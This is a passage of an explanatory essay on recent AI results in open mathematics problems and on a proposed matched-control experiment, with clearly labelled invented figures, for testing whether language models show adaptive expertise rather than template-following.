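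Another problem concerned the chance that a weighted sum of coin flips reaches its average. The contributors considered their main idea to be connecting this to an old conjecture about sets of numbers with non-negative sums. No system made that connection, but ProofCouncil still passed with a partial answer that the referees found partly new.

First Proof (2026) reported better results in October on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, which makes it hard to tell which steps came from existing work.

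### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. That makes about 2*n* pairs, since each pair contains two points. Points farther from the edge have 12 others at distance 5, four along the grid lines and eight at a slant, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances and gives about 6*n* pairs.

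With larger grids and well-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős believed no arrangement could do much better. He expected that, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that power once *n* was large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof, followed by individual comments from nine mathematicians.

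The proof starts from the fact that Erdős's grid is also a number system, in which the point *a* across and *b* up corresponds to the complex number *a* + *bi*. Algebraic number theory studies many larger systems of this kind, called number fields, and measures their size by their degree. In the fields the proof uses, the counterparts of whole numbers form a grid in a space with many complex coordinates, and the number of coordinates rises with the degree.

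A counting argument shows that a suitably refined version of this grid contains many numbers whose coordinates all have length 1. Adding one of these numbers to a grid point gives another grid point one unit away in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each grid point in a bounded region gives a set of points in a plane, with those pairs still one unit apart.

The degree matters because the number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially with it. As an invented example, suppose a field with *d* coordinates gives 100^*d* points, each with 2^*d* partners. Since 2^*d* is about (100^*d*)^0.15, the number of pairs grows like *n*^1.15. The simplified proof gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but any fixed amount above 1 refutes the conjecture.

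The construction works only if the grid doesn't become too sparse as the degree rises. Number theorists could already build infinite sequences of suitable fields with a method by Golod and Shafarevich, and others had used such fields to design codes and sphere packings. The counting argument also resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow without limit was new, and that the key novelty was the two lemmas connecting these fields to the geometry.

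Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that an expert could easily have missed this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's old result whichever field is chosen, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of raising the degree, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail.

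This is good evidence that the model combined methods in a new way. The geometry and the number theory existed separately, and neither solved the problem alone. The nine mathematicians found precedents for most of the parts, but none for the combination. The model produced the mathematics without human help, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. According to Arul Shankar, most of the model's written reasoning was an attempt to find a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many fields and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

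### Erdős problems with published solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. This was useful, especially where a paper used different terms from the problem, but GPT-5 had searched the literature rather than combined methods in a new way.

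An "open" label on a website is therefore weak evidence that a solution is new. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was much more likely to be new, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades and most expected the conjecture to be true, so an earlier published disproof would have been hard to overlook.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable and following the rules from there. The proof shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from those in which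 hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often use a code, which stores a possible solution with so much repetition that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the long code and the short code that researchers already had.

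This suggests that the model did more than combine known methods, whereas most parts of the unit distance proof had precedents. However, Moshkovitz gave her first impressions on the evening of the release, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Specialists may still trace parts of the code to older constructions, as they did with the number fields. That would make the code seem less novel, but it would not cast doubt on the proof, which a computer has checked in the proof language Lean.

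Researchers were also making progress without the AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof rushed to publish their own milestone result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. The positions of these points determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from its predicted value. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a partial result from OpenAI's October release that limits the difference to roughly *x*^(7/8). The result's contribution is presented as making two existing methods compatible. The full hypothesis would lower the limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, this would reduce it from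 about 10¹⁴ to 10⁸.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all four of his computer checks finished without errors.

Besides posing the problem, Alpöge had been preparing to work on it since he was a student, and he chose the general approach of combining two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting. The proof builds on Stepanov's method, which had settled a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. That method uses differentiation to find multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no ordinary derivative, so the method needed a substitute for it.

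The new proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift does part of what multiplicity does. Claude suggested using about √*x* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *x*. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, shows how the proof joins these lifts to Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds, both established tools of number theory. Alpöge says he knows little about parts of this mathematics and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

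Replacing a missing ingredient so that an old method works under new conditions is a clear example of adaptation, but here Alpöge and Claude did it together. Alpöge supplied the analogy and the direction, and Claude supplied technical steps beyond Alpöge's expertise. The proof doesn't show whether Claude would have thought of the analogy alone.

### Known techniques in new places

Many mathematicians think that most AI results apply known techniques to new problems. Some of the best evidence comes from First Proof's June test, where systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. Bloom suggests that some specialists will be a little disappointed that the unit distance proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools. He thinks AI often succeeds by combining great persistence with wide technical knowledge, and by trying approaches that a person would dismiss.

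Much good human mathematics also applies known techniques in new places. Erdős's grid construction used number theory to solve a problem in geometry. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, says that powerful results often come from taking ideas from one field to another. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mocks the double standard by joking that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

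In his contribution to Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers suggests treating novelty as a matter of degree. He proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. A 10-bit hint picks out one of 1,024 directions, few enough for a patient solver to try in turn, while a 40-bit hint picks out one of about a trillion. He adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length.

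He thinks an expert would need a fairly short hint to find the unit distance proof. The hint would be to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and then raise the degree while keeping certain quantities small. He guesses that Guth and Katz's earlier proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer hint. But these are informal estimates made after the fact, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

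Gowers wrote this in May and expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed. The Unique Games proof may be an example, since an expert would presumably need more than a generic hint to arrive at Moshkovitz's "bizarre" code. Nobody has estimated how long a hint the expert would need.

### Failures, effort and human help

Successes with open problems attract far more attention than failures. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems, or about 9%. About 63% of the 372 were complete solutions, so roughly 6% of the attempted problems were completely solved. That rate is remarkable for open mathematics problems, but a reader who saw only the solutions could easily overestimate the model's reliability. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models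 on a random sample of conjectures.

How much a system searches also affects what its success shows. A system that tries thousands of approaches and can reliably check proofs may succeed without knowing in advance which approach is promising. An adaptive expert should be able to judge that. Shankar's account of the unit distance reasoning suggests the model had some of this judgement, but the finished proof alone would not have shown it. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders have little to examine for the rest.

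AI results are also hard to compare with what people could have done. Wood believes that the experts who studied the unit distance proof could have found a counterexample themselves if they had been brought together and had searched for as long. Nobody had a reason to organize such a search before the model succeeded. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), written in August before the Unique Games and Riemann proofs, includes expense, human supervision and success rate in its definition of AI capability. By that standard, the unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, which is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

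None of this work is a matched comparison. First Proof's three systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro come closest, but they differed mainly in software and computing budgets, not training.

The unit distance proof is a well-documented success, and one such success is still enough to refute the claim that models can only repeat templates. It doesn't show how the same model, or any other, got its score on an ordinary benchmark, because a model that can use number fields to solve a geometry problem may still answer a familiar competition question from memory.

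## A matched-control test designed for language models

Researchers have reproduced most parts of the classroom experiments with language models, but usually one at a time. The design proposed below combines controlled practice, matched routine scores and a test with something new to learn. The results used to illustrate it are invented.

### The procedure

Researchers would start with one base model whose training data anyone can search, such as Olmo 3, and proceed as follows:

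1. They teach the model about 20 invented operations on strings of letters, such as putting a hyphen between neighbouring letters or moving the first character to the end.
2. They make 20 copies and randomly assign ten to each of two training routes. Copies on the varied route practise many different pairs of operations a few times each. Copies on the fixed route practise only a few of those pairs, many times each. Both routes cover every operation and use the same training method and number of exercises.
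3. They match the two groups on routine items, which apply single operations, or pairs that both routes included, to new strings.
4. They test all the copies on pairs that neither route included. Each problem asks the model to apply a pair "under the plim rule" and to give its best guess if a term is unfamiliar.
5. Each copy gets every problem twice, in separate conversations, once with a note explaining the plim rule and once with an equally long note about something irrelevant.

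Under the plim rule, an invented resource, the model must apply the two operations in the order given unless the string contains a z, in which case it must swap them. Suppose the problem is to put hyphens between the letters of kqz and then move the first character to the end. The usual order gives -q-zk, but kqz contains a z, so the right answer is q-z-k. The note includes one worked example with two other operations, so the model can't copy the answer from it.

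Half the test strings contain a z, and the test uses only pairs for which the order matters. A model that combines operations perfectly but has not been given the plim rule should therefore score about 50%. This avoids a common problem with invented material, where all scores are zero when the material is withheld because the task is impossible without it.

The main result is how much more the varied group gains from the note than the fixed group does. This difference measures preparation for future learning, as Schwartz and Martin's experiment did. The scores without the note give separate evidence of how well each group combines operations.

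### What the researchers know and control

The researchers know the model's learning history better than a teacher knows a student's, because they have a record of every exercise with the invented operations and pairs. They know less about what the base model had already learned, because it was trained on a great deal of computer code and a search of its training data can miss relevant material. The test therefore only partly answers Rebello's objection that teachers misjudge what is new to a student.

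Random assignment also works better because the copies start out identical. Even copies on the same route later diverge, because chance affects the order of the exercises and sometimes the starting values of added parameters.

The plim rule should be new to both groups because researchers invented it for the test. They can search the training data for the name and for similar rules about strings. But rules with exceptions are familiar in general, so neither route should include practice with notes of this kind. Each new study would also need a new rule, since later models may train on the published one.

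### Equal scores from unequal models

The assumption that equal routine scores mean equal skill is much less secure. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of one added part. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. Their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on items like recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

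*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a similar spread among 278 small models trained from scratch with different random seeds. The models first learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities, which appeared only as code names. They then practised finding the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each practice problem were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median score on new problems of that kind was 89%. On problems that mixed the two regions, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%.

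The models' progress before the angle task also did not show which would do best on the mixed problems. Of the 27 models that were best at predicting their original training text, only two were among the top 15 on those problems.

Yang and Park also tried to turn poor models into good ones. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's outputs left their scores on the mixed problems at about 7%. Training them to reproduce the good model's internal representation of the cities raised their scores to about 28%. Two models can therefore give very similar answers but differ internally in ways that affect how well they solve a new problem.

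BERT is old and Yang and Park's models are tiny, so differences between runs of a large modern model may be smaller. But researchers can't assume these differences are negligible. If they compare only one copy from each route, they could easily mistake luck for an effect of training.

The studies also disagree about where in training the random variation arises. McCoy and colleagues' runs diverged during further training of the same base model. Yang and Park found that the seed used in this later stage usually mattered much less than the seed used in pre-training. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that, on one set of altered items, agreement between models fell from 88% to 82% when their pre-training seeds also differed. Ten copies per route would show whether a result holds for one base model, but extending the conclusion to others would require repeating the experiment with several.

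Researchers can at least match the groups more closely than the Danish study did. They can match them on each operation separately, including hyphenated strings like those that arise halfway through a combination. They can also use the length of the written solution as a rough substitute for speed, and aim for routine scores of around 80%, where differences are still visible. They should confirm the match on new items, because a copy chosen for its score on one test may have done well by chance.

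Matching scores may require stopping one group's training earlier, which would give that group less practice. The researchers should then report two comparisons, one with equal scores and one with equal practice.

### A thousand answers are not a thousand students

A language model can answer the same question a thousand times without remembering its earlier attempts. This gives a precise estimate of how well that model does on the question. But because all the answers come from the same parameters, they can't be used to estimate how well another model would do after the same training.

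Repeated answers to a few questions don't give a precise estimate of the model's wider skill. Suppose a model answers ten questions 100 times each, and always gets five right and five wrong. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a score of 50% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. But only the ten questions are independent observations, so the margin is about 31 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore advises averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the uncertainty from those averages.

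Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers have not agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or a population. In this design, each trained copy is the equivalent of a student because it is assigned to a route separately. The ten copies in a group still share a base model, much as students in a class share a teacher.

Suppose the gain from the note typically varies by 10 points between copies on the same route. With ten copies per route, the 95% margin on the difference between the groups would be about 9 points, even with an unlimited number of questions. With two copies per route, it would be about 43 points. With only one, the margin could not be estimated.

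### Three invented results

The figures in this table are invented. They show accuracy in per cent for one copy from each route, with 200 test problems in each condition:

| Result | Route | Routine items | Without the note | With the note | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours adaptive skill | Varied | 80 | 36 | 66 | +30 |
| | Fixed | 80 | 34 | 38 | +4 |
| Favours templates | Varied | 80 | 36 | 37 | +1 |
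| | Fixed | 80 | 34 | 36 | +2 |
| Ruined by a ceiling | Varied | 99 | 49 | 98 | +49 |
| | Fixed | 99 | 38 | 97 | +59 |

In the first result, the varied copy gained 26 points more than the fixed copy. The two had equal routine scores and did about equally well without the note, so the varied copy seems to have been better at learning the new rule and using it in an unfamiliar combination. If the same pattern appeared across all 20 copies, the training route would probably be the cause.

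In the second result, neither copy learned much from the note. Both may have been following a template, or the note may have been confusing. The wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. A model that ignores the exception will answer -q-zk to the kqz problem and make the same kind of mistake on other strings with a z. As with altered benchmark items, asking the model to restate the rule would show whether it had misunderstood the note.

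The fixed copy's gain in the third result was 10 points larger, but this does not show that it learns better, because the varied copy had almost no room to gain more. The varied copy went from 49% to 98%, and the highest expected scores were about 50% without the note and 100% with it. The routine scores of 99% are also too close to the maximum to show that the copies are well matched. The researchers would have to repeat the test with longer strings or harder operations.

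### How many problems the test needs

When accuracy is near 50%, the variance of one right-or-wrong answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference between the two gains combines four scores. If each score comes from 200 independent problems, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.139, or about 14 percentage points

For the first invented result, the interval around 26 points runs from about 13 to 39. But the test could easily miss a true difference of 10 points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many problems, or 800 in each condition.

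The 200 problems must also be independent. Ten problems that use the same pair of operations are likely to be easy or hard together, so they provide less information than ten with different pairs. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Using the same 200 problems in all four conditions narrows the margin of error. Schwartz and Martin couldn't give a pupil the same problem with and without the worked example because the pupil would remember it, but a model carries nothing over from one attempt when it starts a new conversation. The researchers can calculate the difference between the gains for each problem and then average the results, which removes much of the variation due to some problems being harder than others. If scores on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5 between any two conditions,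 the margin falls from 14 points to about 10.

Averaging several answers to each problem also makes smaller differences between models detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. If two models answer different problems of this kind, one time per problem, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Using the same problems for both models reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

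Averaging several answers per problem can't make up for a small selection of problems. In one of Miller's examples, where a model's chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four answers per problem halve the variance of the model's score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this changes the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. None of these methods reduces the variation between copies.

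### Checks on other explanations

The unfamiliar pairs might be harder than the practised ones. Researchers can rule this out by changing which pairs they leave out of training, so that each pair is new to some copies of the model and familiar to others. For real mathematics problems, where this is rarely possible, they could use the rating scales in Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. These rate problems on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. One scale measures volume, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one but need no better understanding of arithmetic. Another rates how unusual a problem is. A language model assigns the ratings from the problem's text, so researchers would still need to search the training data.

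A group of people should learn the operations and take the same test. If they also ignore the exception for strings with a z, the note is probably unclear. For a fair comparison, the people and the models need similar preparation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people who had received training and feedback understood deeply nested sentences better than language models that had received neither. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

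Other copies should practise only single operations. Like Luchins's unpractised participants, they would show how hard the problems are for a solver with no habit of combining operations in a particular way.

The researchers also need control tasks on which the copies score well above zero and well below 100%. One task could use familiar pairs without the plim rule, and another could be ordinary arithmetic. If the fixed copies also became worse at arithmetic, the training might have damaged their general ability instead of making them rigid.

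All the copies should have the same limits on reasoning length, the same tools and the same number of attempts. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a model may fail a problem because it has too little room to reason, then solve it when given more. Testing at several reasoning limits would show whether the varied group is better at learning the rule or just needs fewer written steps.

After the scored test, the researchers can adapt the later phases of the Danish study by asking each copy to solve some of the problems again in as many ways as it can, and then to choose the best method. For example, a model could carry out the two operations one after the other, or work out where each character will end up and write the answer directly. This would help to distinguish a model that can use only one method from one that can use several but defaults to the standard one. The researchers should score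 each method on whether it works, even if a person wouldn't use it.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't choose how a closed model is trained, but they can test it with and without an invented note. The difference in performance estimates how much the model learns from the note. It doesn't show which earlier training made that learning possible, or whether the problem's combination of methods was new to the model.

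Comparing two closed models with equal routine scores is closer to the Danish study than to Schwartz and Martin's. The models may differ in size, training data, hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning they do, and any of these could explain why one gains more. Sühr and colleagues suggest training models further on the same task to make their knowledge more equal. If a developer lets customers train its models, researchers can give both models the same practice, or assign copies of one model to the two routes. They would then know what the models learned from in this last stage of training, but not in the earlier stages.

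A developer could run the full experiment on its own base model while an outside group writes the plim rule and keeps it secret until the test. This would also let someone search the private training data for the held-out combinations. In tests through a public service, researchers should run the conditions in random order over the same few days, since the developer may change the model without announcing it.

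### Whether human test categories apply to models

Even a well-run version of this experiment might measure something other than adaptive expertise in models. Sühr and colleagues argue against using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists validate their tests on a particular population, and the scores may mean something else outside it.

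One requirement for comparing groups is measurement invariance. Among individuals with the same level of the underlying trait, the scores should follow the same distribution whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here *F* is the distribution of the score *X*, ξ is the level of the trait and *g* is the group. The shortcuts in the Danish test would probably fail this requirement. A pupil who uses one saves effort and avoids carrying. A model that can add the columns almost instantly and without error has much less reason to use a shortcut, so if it didn't use one, that would not be a sign of poor understanding.

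Fodor (2025) similarly argues in *Line Goes Up?* that a problem that requires insight from a person may not require it from a model. On the science benchmark GPQA, early models did about equally well on the hardest questions and the easier ones, whereas human experts had a much larger lead over non-experts on the hardest. Fodor suspects that the models relied on superficial clues. Their knowledge may also have differed from people's, so that the questions people find hard were no harder for them.

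Results from many benchmarks also give reason to doubt labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If these were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. In a smaller comparison, the scoring format was a better predictor than the intended ability of how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models.

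In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) studied the labels by switching off parameters inside a model. In one part of the network at a time, they switched off the about 1% of parameters that seemed most important for a given ability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K depended more on the parameters linked to recalling facts and understanding relationships than on those linked to quantitative reasoning. Because parameters can serve several abilities, this is suggestive evidence about the benchmark and doesn't fully explain how the model does arithmetic.

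Model size can create the appearance of a general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that methods developed to find human abilities in test scores often mainly measure model size when applied to language models. A method that accounted for size predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than one that treated benchmark scores as direct measures of ability. All the copies in the proposed experiment are the same size, so size cannot explain an apparent general ability.

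Human categories can be a sensible starting point even if models don't think like people. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for starting with theories of human ability because readers will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Researchers should state in advance how the ability relates to other abilities, then check whether the scores show those relationships. If they don't, the benchmark may be faulty or the category may need to change for models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, also finds a need for better standards and offers a checklist.

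Categories adapted from human psychology can also be useful for predicting how models perform. Zhou and colleagues rated more than 16,000 problems on their scales and used the ratings to predict which ones each of 15 models would solve. Their predictions were better than those of methods without such categories when the tasks and benchmarks were unfamiliar. This is good evidence that the scales capture something about the models, although it doesn't show that a model uses the same mental processes as a person.

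Desai and colleagues also found one clear separation. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked them very differently from tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Researchers had designed the second kind to catch a failure that the first kind misses. Routine and adaptive skill might separate in the same way on problems designed to tell them apart, even though ordinary benchmarks do not separate them.

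The proposed experiment could test this by measuring both skills in two formats, such as strings of letters and moves on a small grid. Copies that gain more from a note about strings should also gain more from a note about the grid, and this correlation should be stronger than the one between gains from the string note and routine scores on strings. Otherwise the test may mainly measure skill with strings.

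Estimating this correlation requires more copies than the main comparison. With 20 copies, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100, the number that McCoy and colleagues trained, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.63. If the correlation were close to zero, the researchers could still report that varied practice helped models learn a new string rule, but they would have little reason to call the result adaptive expertise.
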